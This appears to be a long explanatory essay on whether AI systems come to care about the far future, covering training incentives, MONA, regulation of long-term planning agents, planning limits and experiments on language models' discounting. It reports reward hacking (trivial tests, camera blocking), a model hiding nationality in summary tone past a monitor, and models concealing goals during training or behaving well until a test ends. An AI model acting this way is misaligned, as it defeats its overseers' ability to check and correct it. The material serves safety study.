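Long-term goals might sometimes survive because they improve a model's behaviour in training. Suppose a model neglects its assigned work to satisfy its curiosity during the current episode. It would earn more reward if it wanted to satisfy its curiosity over many years and did the work for now so that the developers wouldn't change it. A training update that extended its concern further into the future could therefore increase its reward.

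Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously but doubts that training would easily find it. Training changes a model in tiny steps that each generally have to raise the reward. If a step extended the model's curiosity from one hour to two, the model might still have no reason to protect its goals from change. He compares this to slightly adjusting the connections in the brain of a man who mostly wants to spend time with his family, to try to make him care about the next trillion years. The model would also have to keep working out when cooperation served its long-term goal, which takes effort that a model with a simpler motive could use on the task. Carlsmith doesn't rule this possibility out, because training adjusts so many parameters at once that intuitions about what small steps can achieve are unreliable.

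### An experiment with supposedly short-sighted learners

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested whether learners that should consider only their present reward would give up some of it for later reward.

In their main test, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own past, cooperating or defecting in each round. Cooperating lowers its score by half a point in the current round and raises it by one point in the next. A learner that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, while one that always defects averages minus half a point. But the researchers set γ to 0, so the updates were supposed to consider only the current round, in which defecting always scores higher. A learner passed the test if it mostly defected.

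Learners that used an ordinary algorithm much like the one in the formula above passed almost every time. Each would have scored higher in the long run by cooperating, but its updates did not depend on that long-run score. This supports Carlsmith's point that a training process can limit its incentives to a single episode even when the model's actions affect later episodes.

The results changed when the researchers added a second layer of selection, *population-based training*. Many learners trained side by side, and at regular intervals copies of the best 20% replaced the worst 20%. In large populations, the learners often came to cooperate. Learners that had been cooperating tended to have higher scores at each selection, so they were more likely to be copied, even though their own updates favoured defecting. Cooperation was more common when selection was more frequent.

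Selection favoured cooperation even when it took place after every round and so measured only the current reward. The researchers' explanation is that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the last round, and so receives a bonus now for that earlier cooperation. Selection can therefore favour the habit of cooperating without measuring any of its later benefits.

A single learner can pick up the same pattern. In *Q-learning*, a learner estimates the reward that each action brings and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. With γ at 0, three of five Q-learners still cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time. When one of these learners started to defect, most of its defections soon came after earlier defections and earned low rewards, which lowered its estimate for defecting until it was close to its estimate for cooperating. In another set of five runs, which Carlsmith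 reproduces, two learners ended up cooperating.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that could make its predictions more accurate by changing which users stayed and what interested them. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate faster, but its users' interests also shifted faster and further. Among recommenders that were less than 60% accurate, the added selection didn't increase these shifts, which suggests that only fairly capable recommenders could benefit from such shifts.

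The researchers proposed moving each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so that another learner would benefit from its sacrifice. This greatly reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, although learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time when populations were small and selection was very frequent. Moving the learners didn't work well for the recommender.

The experiment is good evidence that setting γ to 0 in a program doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour, but weak evidence that training creates concern for the future. In the population-based version of the prisoner's dilemma, a learner's whole policy was a single number that set its chance of defecting, so it couldn't represent the next round, let alone care about it. Its cooperation was a habit that brought a reward one round later, and nothing in the set-up rewarded it for looking indefinitely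 far ahead.

### One set of odds for reward-seeking models

For large models, we have to rely mainly on judgement. An informal analysis from 2026 considers which reward a model would want if it pursued reward for its own sake. For systems in the near future, its author tentatively gives a 55% chance that such a model would care only about reward in the current episode, and a 45% chance that it would also care about reward beyond that episode. The 45% is made up of a 25% chance that the model would hide this concern during training to protect it from change and a 20% chance that it would not hide it.

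The main reasons for favouring the current episode are that near-future models will probably be bad at protecting their goals, that their ideas of what counts as themselves seem easy to change, and that training is likely to include some episodes that interact. The two kinds of reward-seeker also have much in common, so a small update might turn one into the other. A model that wants reward for its other copies will often see an easy chance to help them at its own expense, whereas a model that wants paperclips rarely gets a chance to make any during training, so it has less reason to reveal itself.

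Processes outside the training updates could still favor concern for the future. A model that wants reward in future episodes has a reason to pass its developers' safety tests so that they will release it, while a model that cares only about the current episode has no reason to care whether it is released. After release, copies that leave notes for one another might also gradually spread concern beyond the current episode.

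These percentages did not come from an experiment, and they apply only if a model pursues reward. They also give little information about how far ahead the model would look. A model has a beyond-episode goal whether it cares about just its next few episodes or about every future episode. The 45% covers both cases, so it does not estimate how likely a model is to have an infinite horizon.

### Training without long-run reward

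Thornley worried that an agent with no patience would flail about, because it would consider only its next action. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", describes a way to train such an agent to do useful work. After each step, an overseer judges how useful the action is likely to be later, and the agent gets that judgement as part of its reward for the step. The algorithm then updates the agent on that step's reward alone, which amounts to setting γ to 0. The agent can learn to take the first steps of a long plan, but only if the overseer can see in advance that they are good.

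The MONA training method is designed to prevent multi-step cheating. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent can benefit from an early action that corrupts a later evaluation, even if nobody understands what it did. MONA doesn't count the later reward towards the early action, so that reward gives the agent no reason to set up the trick.

The researchers compared the two methods in three small settings, giving both the same reward at each step. In the first setting, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on their correctness, not their thoroughness. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any code would pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA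 got a lower measured reward, but its code did better on the held-back tests.

In the second setting, a language model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decide from the summary alone. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model that hid the nationality in the tone of its summaries. For instance, it described an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality didn't catch this. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its results.

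The third setting was a simple grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. The episode ended when the camera detected the box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one of two boxes and then push both into the hole for a double reward. The MONA agent pushed in only one box. Cheating became more likely as the researchers increased the number of steps of reward the agent took into account.

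The protection depends on what the approval is based on. In one version of the loan test, the researchers based it on what happened when a fixed copy of the model completed the task. The cheating returned because the model learned to write summaries that steered the fixed copy's decision. Approval has to reflect whether a plan looks good to the overseer beforehand, rather than its actual results.

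MONA can't prevent an agent from gaining reward through a trick that takes only one step. An agent trained this way would also be unlikely to find a brilliant plan that no overseer could recognise. The researchers give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016 that baffled expert players and turned out to be excellent. Because the method could make agents less capable in this way, they advised against using it on the systems of early 2025 and recommended better monitoring instead.

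MONA also removes only the incentives that come from reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues note that if developers give a model a character of its own, it may still pursue aims that its rewards never encouraged. A broad idea of self learned in pretraining could survive for the same reason. But the results show that an agent can carry out useful early steps of a plan without being rewarded for what happens later.

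### What developers and customers select

Selection continues after training. Developers usually train several versions of a model, test them and release the one they like best, and customers then choose among competing products. These choices can create incentives that the training updates don't. In an example from Carlsmith, developers train 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each and keep the one that does best in the last game. If an agent can sacrifice early games to play better in the last one, the final choice favours agents that do so, even if each update considers only one game. Carlsmith expects this kind of selection to be much weaker than training, because an update adjusts every parameter directly while a developer only chooses between finished models.

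Selection may still favor more patient systems for a long time. Companies will pay for systems that can finish long projects, and Carlsmith expects developers to have incentives to build them. Suppose an agent can either earn 50 units of reward today or complete a 90-day project and earn 100. If it discounts geometrically, it will choose the project only if a reward 90 days away keeps at least half its weight, which requires a daily discount factor γ of about 0.9923 or more. Its effective horizon, the time that carries half of its total weight, is then at least 90 days, or about 130 days on the rougher measure 1/(1−γ). Customers who want the project done will therefore stop using less patient agents.

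They have no such reason to prefer an agent with a horizon of 900 years to one with a horizon of a year, since both will finish. The demand for long projects sets a minimum horizon that rises with the length of the projects, but it doesn't require concern for what happens after the work is delivered. Developers can also lower the minimum by rewarding an agent at each milestone. A system that works on one project after another for decades could still ignore everything after some later cut-off, just as the parcel scheduler ignores everything after midnight.

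Economic competition might favour patience without any such limit. In *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium with Heterogeneous Households*, the economist Robert Becker (1980) modelled households that live forever, differ in time preference and cannot borrow against their future wages. A household saves more when the return on capital exceeds its rate of time preference and spends its savings when the return is lower. As the most patient household saves, capital becomes more plentiful and the return falls, until it is too low for anyone else to keep saving. In the long run, the most patient household owns all the capital and the others live on their wages.

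Becker's households all live forever, so lifespan can't explain why some end up richer than others. Over an endless life, small differences in patience have time to produce large differences in wealth. Suppose two investors start with equal wealth, live entirely off their capital and earn the same return. Under a common assumption about utility, each spends a share of its wealth every year equal to its rate of time preference. If those rates are 1% and 3%, the more patient investor is about seven times as rich after a century and about 22,000 times as rich after 500 years.

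For this to apply to AI systems, they would have to own capital, or at least control it for their own purposes. If a company owns an AI and receives what it earns, the owners' patience determines how much the company reinvests. The systems would also have to differ in patience and keep those differences for a long time. If developers replace a model every year and its successor has different preferences, the effects of competition have little time to accumulate. And the most patient system would have to survive long enough to benefit, without anyone taxing away its gains, seizing its property or shutting it down.

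The process also slows down as the competitors become more patient. If one investor has a time preference of 0.01% a year and the other has none, the second needs about 23,000 years to become ten times as rich as the first. In the earlier example of an agent with a 1% chance of lasting forever, a time preference of 0.01% halved the permanent case's share of the total. Competition could plausibly remove a time preference of several per cent a year, but would take a very long time to produce the near-perfect neutrality that the example depends on. Competition also rewards saving rather than patience itself, and an impatient system might save because a patient owner told it to.

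### A proposal to restrict long-term planning agents

The limits of training offer little reassurance if customers want agents that pursue distant goals and developers are free to build them. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the law bar developers from building *long-term planning agents* above some level of capability, and that governments strictly control the resources needed to build them. It defines these agents as algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer whichever plan they expect to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon.

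Their main reason is that nobody could test such an agent properly. Finding out whether it would escape human control would require giving it a real chance to escape. In an interview with the Center for AI Policy, Michael Cohen said that researchers might fool weaker agents with a fake opportunity, but an agent able to recognise the test would behave well until it was over. Researchers would therefore learn little about stronger agents from years of successful tests on weaker ones.

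Cohen suggested that a law could decide which systems are too capable by using a list of dangerous capabilities and the amount of computing power used in training, though he called the second measure crude. He would exempt systems trained with too little computing power to be a threat. He would also exempt systems that purely imitate people, because he expects these to use their abilities only as a person would. He accepted that the rules would block some harmless agents, and wanted the rules relaxed once researchers learn to tell harmless agents from dangerous ones.

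The definition depends on the horizon of an agent's goal, regardless of how long the agent could survive. A system that could run for centuries would fall outside the rules if its designers built it to care only about the current hour. Cohen has proposed a similar design, in which an agent works with a person in a sealed room and cares only about its reward in the current episode. The episode ends before the door opens, so nothing the agent does to the outside world can affect that reward. He acknowledged that the sealed room would make the agent inconvenient for some uses. It would be hard to sell to a company that wants fast, constant contact with its customers.

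The definition's weak point is the word "designed". A model that learns a beyond-episode goal from short episodes or from pretraining may plan for the long term even though nobody designed it to. A law based only on the developers' intentions would not cover that model. Regulators could assess the finished model instead, but they would then have to measure goals that it might be hiding.

Later proposals use different criteria. CFG, a European think tank, recommended that governments at an international AI summit prohibit long-term planning agents until someone proves them safe. Its definition covers systems that can devise and carry out complex, multi-step strategies, guided by rewards that people assign and by internal goals that people can't see. This definition emphasizes planning depth more, so it could include an agent that plans an elaborate project but cares about nothing after the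 deadline. *Position* (2025), which cites Cohen and colleagues among the researchers worried about human extinction, argues for regulating AI agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. Regulators could check these sequences more easily than an agent's goals, but an agent can take a long series of actions without caring about the distant future.

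## Limited lookahead and learned rules of thumb

An agent can care about the distant future and still be unable to work out how its actions would affect it. The simplest way to plan is to consider every possible sequence of actions and pick the best. With b options at each of d steps, there are b^d sequences. Ten options over 20 steps give 10²⁰ sequences, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 3,200 years to check them all. A computer a thousand times faster could look only three steps further in the same time.

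### What sampling saves

Chance adds to the problem, because one action can lead to many situations. *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) showed that a planner doesn't have to consider them all. The algorithm needs only a simulator that takes a situation and an action and returns a reward and one possible next situation. It tries each action C times from the current situation, then C times from each situation that results, and so on to a depth of H steps. It then works back up, averaging over the samples and assuming that the agent will take the best action at each point.

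With k actions, this tree has about (kC)^H branches. That number doesn't depend on how many situations the world has, so the method works even if there are infinitely many. But the number of branches still grows exponentially with the depth, H.

A more patient agent needs a deeper tree. The algorithm can stop once all later rewards, after discounting, add up to less than some tolerance. If the tolerance is 1% of the largest possible total, the tree must be 90 steps deep when γ is 0.95 and 459 steps deep when γ is 0.99. Even with only two actions and three samples of each, the 90-step tree has about 10⁷⁰ branches. No finite depth is enough for a time-neutral agent with an endless future.

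Kearns and colleagues also proved that any planner relying on a simulator alone will face exponential growth in some problems. Their proof uses a problem with H two-way forks in a row and a reward at only one of the 2^H ends. Nothing along the way indicates where the reward is, so the planner has to search for it.

Many problems are easier than that. If different routes lead to the same situations, a planner can merge them, and the work then grows only in proportion to the depth. In *Graph Sparse Sampling*, Lev-Yehudi and Indelman (2026) apply a related idea to continuous problems such as controlling a moving machine. Their planner uses one shared set of sampled futures to evaluate many possible actions. They prove that the number of samples it needs grows polynomially with depth, not exponentially, if the shared set covers the situations each action is likely to lead to and some other conditions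 hold.

Some questions about the future need no search. Anyone who knows a fixed interest rate can calculate a balance 500 years ahead as easily as next year's. In the forum debate about discounting, one participant used cases like this to argue that an agent short of computing power can switch to a rougher calculation instead of ignoring the distant future. The opponent gave the equally valid example of the board game Go, where a slow program can't look 150 moves ahead however heavily it weights the result.

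Planning to a literally infinite depth is sometimes impossible for any computer. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that, for agents that see only part of their situation and have unlimited time, no program can decide in every case whether some plan would reach the goal with more than a given probability.

### When a shorter plan works better

A planner's model of the world also contains errors, and deeper plans rely more heavily on them. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, tested this effect by using two separate discount factors. They fixed the one that measured the agent's performance at 0.99 and varied the one the planner used to choose actions.

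The researchers generated 1,000 small random worlds, each with ten situations and two actions. The planner estimated each world's rules from 5, 10, 20 or 50 records of random behaviour, each ten steps long. It then found the best policy for its estimated rules at planning discount factors from 0 to 0.99, and the researchers scored each policy in the original world, using a discount factor of 0.99. On average, the best planning discount factor rose from about 0.4 to about 0.65 as the amount of data increased. A factor of 0.65 gives an effective horizon of less than two steps, compared with 69 steps for 0.99.

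Jiang and colleagues explain the result as overfitting. A planner with a γ of 0 takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward, so mistakes about where actions lead can't affect it. As γ rises, more policies can be optimal, depending on the planner's estimate of where actions lead. A world with ten situations and two actions has 1,024 possible policies. With known rewards, at least 256 of these could be optimal at a high enough γ. When data is scarce, one of them will often look excellent only because of an error in that estimate.

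In a second experiment, the planner had an accurate simulator but could sample only 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible futures. An intermediate planning depth always earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of samples. More data or computing power can therefore make an agent plan further ahead without changing what it cares about. An observer might also mistake a planner for impatient because it chose as if its γ were 0.6, even though choosing that way earned it the most reward it could get, measured with a γ of 0.99.

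A later paper, *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2024), suggests that the advantage of shallow planning may be greater when an agent sees only part of its surroundings. It also draws on a theorem that bears on infinite horizons. In any problem with finitely many situations and actions, the best policy stops changing once the discount factor is above a certain threshold. For the agent that could shut down and receive 0.6 per step, or wait 100 steps and then receive 0.9, that threshold was about 0.996. Agents with effective horizons of 200 steps and a billion steps would both stay on.

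A planner with accurate beliefs may also lose little by planning less far ahead than its goal extends. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari examine which features of a problem limit the loss. One is how much the agent's actions influence which situations come next. If they have no influence, the agent loses nothing by taking the best immediate reward each time.

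Sometimes limited lookahead loses nothing. *How long is long enough?* (2024), a paper on scheduling energy storage, uses the term *forecast horizon* for a planning period long enough that no later prices could change the best decision now. Suppose it is best to empty a battery during tomorrow evening's peak, whatever happens to prices afterwards. Next week's prices then do not affect today's decision, even if the operator intends to run the battery forever.

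Robotics researchers encounter model error in *world models*, programs that learn to predict how the surroundings will respond to actions. Each prediction becomes the input for the next, so small errors compound. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) adds that a planner searching for the best plan may find one that appears to work only because of the model's mistakes. In tests reported in *ProWorld* (2026), the success rate rose from 66% to 78% as the lookahead grew from three steps to five, then fell to 60% at 20 steps. *HaM-World* (2026) found that the best lookahead was between 6 and 14 steps on each of four tasks.

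### Chaos and opponents

In chaotic systems such as the weather, even tiny errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubled every two days, making the first measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only about 20 days. Averages can stay predictable for much longer, so a planner can still prepare for a future too distant to plan in detail. For example, it can expect the winter ten years from now to be cold and insulate a building, even though it can't predict whether it will rain on a particular day.

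In a contest, the future also depends on rivals' plans. *Fast Planning in Stochastic Games* (2013) extends sparse sampling to two-player games. The algorithm guarantees that neither player could gain much by abandoning it while the other follows it. But a real rival may use a different method, or change its strategy after seeing what the planner does. An AI that competes with equally capable systems may not be able to plan much further ahead by adding computers, because its rivals can add them too.

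### Estimates in place of search

When a chess program reaches the limit of its search, it usually estimates how good each resulting position is. A *value estimate* V is a prediction, often learned from experience, of the discounted reward that will follow from a situation. A planner that searches n steps then chooses actions to maximise the expected value of

γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γⁿrₙ + γⁿV(sₙ)

where sₙ is the situation it expects to be in after step n. If V were perfectly accurate, a planner that looked one step ahead would choose as well as one that searched forever. The value estimate also contains a time preference of its own, because its training used some discount factor. A one-step planner with a V learned at γ = 0.999 can act more patiently than a deep planner with a V learned at γ = 0.5.

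Estimates of this kind reduce the benefit of extra search. In a control task from *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent that combined search with a learned estimate did much better with five steps of lookahead than with one, but ended up no better with nine than with five.

A planner with perfect predictions can still fail if it poorly estimates how close an outcome is to the goal. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) studied simulated robot arms that predicted five steps ahead and chose the actions whose outcome looked closest to the goal. This guided the arm reliably only when the goal was five to ten steps away, but the tasks took 16 to 53 steps. A predictor 81 times larger didn't help. Even with an exact simulator, success fell from 92% for goals five steps away to 41% for goals 20 steps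 away. For goals beyond the predicted steps, good and bad plans looked about equally close to the goal. With the learned predictor, the robots completed 76% of the longer tasks when an expert's demonstration supplied nearby subgoals, compared with 30% without subgoals.

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports a similar problem and a better way to score plans. With the original measure, the planner's success rate fell from 94% to 26% when the goal was four times further away. With a learned estimate of how reachable the goal was, the rate was 98% at both distances. But with another prediction model, whose predicted situations drifted away from real ones, the planner succeeded 34% of the time using the learned estimate and 70% using a simpler score.

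Deeper lookahead is one remedy for a bad estimate, because looking n steps ahead multiplies V by γⁿ. At γ = 0.99, V's weight is 95% after five steps and 13% after 200. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) trained agents on imagined futures that were often 64 to 512 steps long, ending each one when the predictions of several learned models diverged too much. Agents trained on short futures failed because they relied on estimates that were far too optimistic. The best depth therefore depends on whether the predictions or the estimate of what follows them is less reliable.

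Planners can also plan further ahead by taking larger steps. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a model that predicted in small steps was more accurate up to one second ahead, but one that covered the whole period in a single step was more accurate from about 1.5 seconds. People similarly plan a career in years instead of hours.

### Rules that look far-sighted

An agent can do well in the long run without predicting it, by following rules that work over many lengths of time. One such rule is to keep options open. In the example from Turner and colleagues, going to the room with more options was best at least as often as going to the other room, however patient the agent was. An agent trained on short episodes can therefore learn a rule that also works over much longer periods.

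Saving resources works in a similar way. Suppose developers train a warehouse robot in one-day episodes, and it learns to recharge whenever its battery falls below 40%, because robots that waited longer often stopped before evening. If the company runs the robot for ten years, the rule will help keep it working throughout. An observer might conclude that the robot values its long-term survival, although neither its training nor its planning extended past the end of the day. A young squirrel that buries nuts before its first winter is a natural example.

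A rule and a plan can lead to different behavior when conditions change. If the company will scrap the robot at noon and the battery can last until then, a robot that planned for its remaining tasks would skip the recharge, but a robot following the rule would still go to the charger. If the rule-following robot moved to a warehouse with very slow chargers, it might spend most of the day plugged in. Other rules of thumb can fail too, such as saving goods when they spoil in storage, or keeping options open when the best one expires during the wait.

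A learned rule of thumb could lead an AI to hoard resources or avoid danger, so neither behavior is good evidence that it cares about the far future. But proof that an AI is indifferent to the far future wouldn't show that it will leave resources alone. A rule to recharge when the battery drops below 40% has a stopping point, a full battery, but a rule to take any spare computer might have none, even in a system that never considers next week.

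### Is long-term thinking convergent?

Some writers on AI safety go beyond the claim that habits can resemble foresight. They call long-term thinking *convergent*, meaning that it is likely to arise in any sufficiently capable system, whatever the system was trained to do.

The argument starts with the claim that a system that becomes competent over short periods also learns a great deal about long ones. If a system has to handle a rock for the next ten seconds, it helps to represent the rock as a solid object that keeps its shape, and that description will still be true next century. The same applies to buildings, debts and institutions.

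The dispute is over the next step, from knowing about distant effects to caring about them. Defenders of convergence accept that a capable agent could strongly prefer near-term outcomes, but they consider such an agent unnatural. Nobody knows how to train the ability to think about distant effects without also training motives to bring them about. A system that can manage long projects may contain parts that pursue long-term subgoals, and these parts may influence its behaviour even if its overall goal is short-term. The defenders expect that if someone searched for programs that think well about the distant future, the first thousand found would also care about it.

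Opponents reply with the orthogonality thesis. An agent that would always take one paperclip now over 100 in a minute could still know that a rock will last for a thousand years. In planners with an explicit discount factor, like those Jiang and colleagues tested, changing that number alone makes the planner more or less patient.

That example applies less well to a language model, which has no such number to change. Its knowledge and motives come from the same training and may depend on many of the same parameters. The convergence argument is more plausible for systems like these than for chess programs, but it is still an intuition about what training tends to produce, because nobody has carried out the imagined search. MONA is some evidence against the argument, since its agents learned useful first steps without any reward for what came later.

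Even if the defenders are right, their argument depends on what a system can do rather than how long it can last, and caring about projects that take years is still far from having an infinite planning horizon.

### Many motives instead of one

*Shard theory* casts doubt on both sides' tendency to describe an AI as having one goal and one attitude to time. In *The shard theory of human values* (2022), Quintin Pope and Alex Turner suggest that reward builds up many separate influences on behaviour, which they call *shards*. Each shard becomes active in situations similar to those where earlier rewards strengthened it.

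A coding agent might have separate shards for fixing a failed test, pleasing the user, and saving its work before it closes a program. The test-fixing shard might concern the next few minutes and the work-saving shard the next few weeks. The agent would then have no single discount factor. It could be patient about files and impatient about tests, so measuring its patience in one setting would be a poor guide to its patience in the other.

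*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) offers some support for the theory. Researchers examined a small network that had learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, depending on the maze. However, a game-playing network is very different from a large language model, and the theory rests mostly on arguments about how people acquire their values.

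The balance between shards might also change. If an agent can influence its own future training, a shard that concerns the distant future has more to gain from that influence than one that concerns the next few minutes. The long-term shard might gradually come to dominate, making the agent act more like one with a single long-term goal. But short-term shards might keep interrupting the long-term shard's plans before it became dominant. Which outcome is more likely depends on how the shards interact, and the theory doesn't yet predict this in any detail.

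### What METR's time horizon measures

Reports on AI progress often use "time horizon" in another sense. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to an AI model. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

A model with a horizon of four hours doesn't necessarily plan four hours ahead. It may finish the task in ten minutes with very little planning. For example, it could run a program, fix the first error, and repeat this 40 times without considering more than the next repair. A chess problem that takes a person five minutes can require searching much further ahead.

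The measure can also rise because a model makes fewer mistakes, even if it plans no further ahead. Suppose a model has a constant chance of a fatal error for each minute of human working time in a task. Its 50% time horizon then works like a machine's median life under a constant hazard rate. If better training cut the error rate from 1% to 0.1% per minute, the horizon would grow from 69 minutes to 693.

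METR's figure doesn't measure concern for the future either. A model gets the same score for a finished task whether it cares about the next century or about nothing after the task ends. The figure does help show how long a project a model could carry out, so it is relevant to the danger from a model with long-term goals. Testing whether a model has such goals means making it choose between sooner and later outcomes.

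## How current language models weigh the near and the far future

Psychologists and economists usually measure time preference by offering a choice between a smaller reward sooner and a larger reward later. If someone is indifferent between $80 today and $100 in a year, they give a reward a year away 80% of the weight of an immediate one. Researchers repeat this measurement for several delays and fit a curve to the results. They can ask a language model the same questions.

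*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) compared small language models with people on a standard set of 27 money questions. People's answers to such questions tend to fit the hyperbolic curve 1/(1 + kd), where d is the delay and a higher k means steeper discounting. The models' k was below 0.005, three to eight times lower than the human figure of about 0.013. If k is measured per day, as it usually is with these questions, a reward loses half its weight after about 11 weeks for people and roughly 8 to 20 months for the models.

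So these models chose more patiently than people, but the result is little evidence of how they weigh the far future. If a model's k is 0.002 per day, its hyperbolic curve gives a reward six months away about 73% of its full weight. A geometric curve can pass through the same point, but at 1,000 years the hyperbolic weight is about 0.001, while the geometric weight has more than 270 zeros after the decimal point. Answers about the next few months can't show that either curve still holds after centuries.

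The hyperbolic formula can make even an impatient person appear to have an infinite planning horizon. If the future is endless, the formula's weights add up to infinity, so no finite period contains half of the total. Yet someone with a k of 0.013 per day would rather have $100 now than $190 in 11 weeks. The infinite horizon comes from applying the formula to delays far longer than those it was fitted to.

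The money is also imaginary, and a language model receives nothing whichever option it picks. Its answer may reflect what people have written about such choices or the sensible financial advice its training rewarded. Even a real preference for early payment need not be a time preference, since the recipient could invest the money. The answers are better evidence of how a model would advise a customer or manage the customer's savings than of what it would pursue for itself.

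### How far instructions shift the choices

In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models from six companies eight choices between a sooner and a later payment. The later payment was always 20 cents in four weeks. The sooner payment, due in one week, fell from 20 cents in the first question to 13 cents in the eighth. Each model had to name the first question at which it would choose to wait, and the researchers converted its answer into a discount factor between 0.62 and 0.95 for the three-week difference.

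A model gets the top score, 0.95, if it prefers 20 cents in four weeks to 19 cents in one week. A time-neutral agent would make that choice, but so would an agent that discounts by slightly less than 5% every three weeks, whose effective horizon is only about 40 weeks. The test can identify very impatient answers, but it can't distinguish a horizon of a year from an infinite one.

Before asking the questions, the researchers told each model to be either future-oriented or present-oriented. The largest possible shift between the two instructions was 0.33. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, which both work through a problem before answering, came close to that. The other ten models fell well short. GPT-4o shifted in the opposite direction, discounting more heavily when told to be future-oriented. When asked the same question repeatedly, some models, including Grok-3, gave the same answer every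 time, while GPT-4o and a small Llama model gave scattered answers.

For the two responsive models, a single sentence shifted the measured discount factor across nearly its whole range, though it did not change how long either model could run. It is hard to say which of the answers, if any, reflects the model's "own" time preference, because every answer depends on an instruction or the lack of one.

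Other instructions gave the models a role. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini favoured later payment when playing a finance minister and earlier payment when playing a person living through a national disaster. Telling a model that it lived in Iran, Europe or the United States made no clear difference.

When told to act as an AI agent, both models gave future-oriented answers. Mazyaki and colleagues conclude that models which understand the difference between present and future orientation tend to consider themselves future-oriented. The models may have learned from human writing that fictional and real AIs are calculating. The instruction didn't mention lifespan, so the result doesn't show that they were patient because an AI can expect a long life. They followed the instruction to act as a finance minister just as readily, so their answers as an AI agent may also reflect the assigned role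 rather than their own prospects.

### Answers that don't follow a discount curve

A discount curve describes a model's preferences only if the model's answers respond sensibly to both the amount and the delay. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested this with models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families. In one set of questions, the models chose between a smaller sum today and $25, $55 or $85 after 7 to 180 days. A second set used payments between $6 and $57 and delays of up to six weeks.

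The researchers fitted the formula

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b₁d + b₂r)

where d is the extra delay, r is the percentage by which the later payment is larger, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If a model discounts the future, a longer delay should make it less likely to wait, and a larger premium should make it more likely. The premium needed for an even chance of waiting should therefore rise with the delay.

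Most of the models didn't follow this pattern. For Qwen3-4B, the required premium fell as the delay grew, as though a longer wait made the later payment more attractive. Extreme patience doesn't explain this, because a time-neutral agent would take the larger payment whatever the delay. The result looks more like a failure to combine amounts and delays than an attitude to the future.

Qwen3-8B most clearly showed the expected pattern of requiring larger premiums for longer delays. But the curve fitted to its answers depended on whether it reasoned at length before answering, so the same weights can give two different measurements of patience.

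Tak and colleagues also found that models which reasoned before answering made more consistent choices overall. With reasoning on, Qwen3-4B came close to maximising expected value in simple gambles, but its choices about time followed no sensible discount curve. The expected-utility case for caring about the far future depends on an agent weighing both probability and time coherently.

These findings limit how far the claim in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that language models develop coherent value systems in training can be extended. That paper includes temporal discounting among the values to examine, along with political values and power-seeking. A model could have fairly coherent preferences about politics or risk and still have no stable discount rate. However, Tak and colleagues tested only a few openly available models, and stronger models may do better.

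### Choices with a deadline

Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested whether models take a deadline into account and found a large gap between weaker and stronger models. Their 960 prompts offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. Some prompts set a date by which the investment had to serve its purpose. If that date was one to five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time.

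When the larger sum would arrive after the deadline, Qwen3-4B still chose it in 47 to 53% of cases. Its choices depended mainly on the order in which the options appeared, and the size of the larger sum made almost no difference. Without a deadline, its preference stayed stable when the researchers swapped the order of the options. A researcher who used only the version without a deadline could easily have concluded that the model had a settled and meaningful attitude to time.

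Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude models, got 95 to 100% of these choices right. The smaller Claude models did so using a simple two-way rule that failed at longer horizons.

This tests a goal's period of concern, not time preference, because money that arrives after the deadline is useless for the stated purpose however patient the investor is. The strong models' answers show that a capable system can ignore a large distant reward when its assigned goal doesn't cover that date, but not whether a model with some other goal would keep to a time limit over weeks of independent work.

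### Where one model represents the preference

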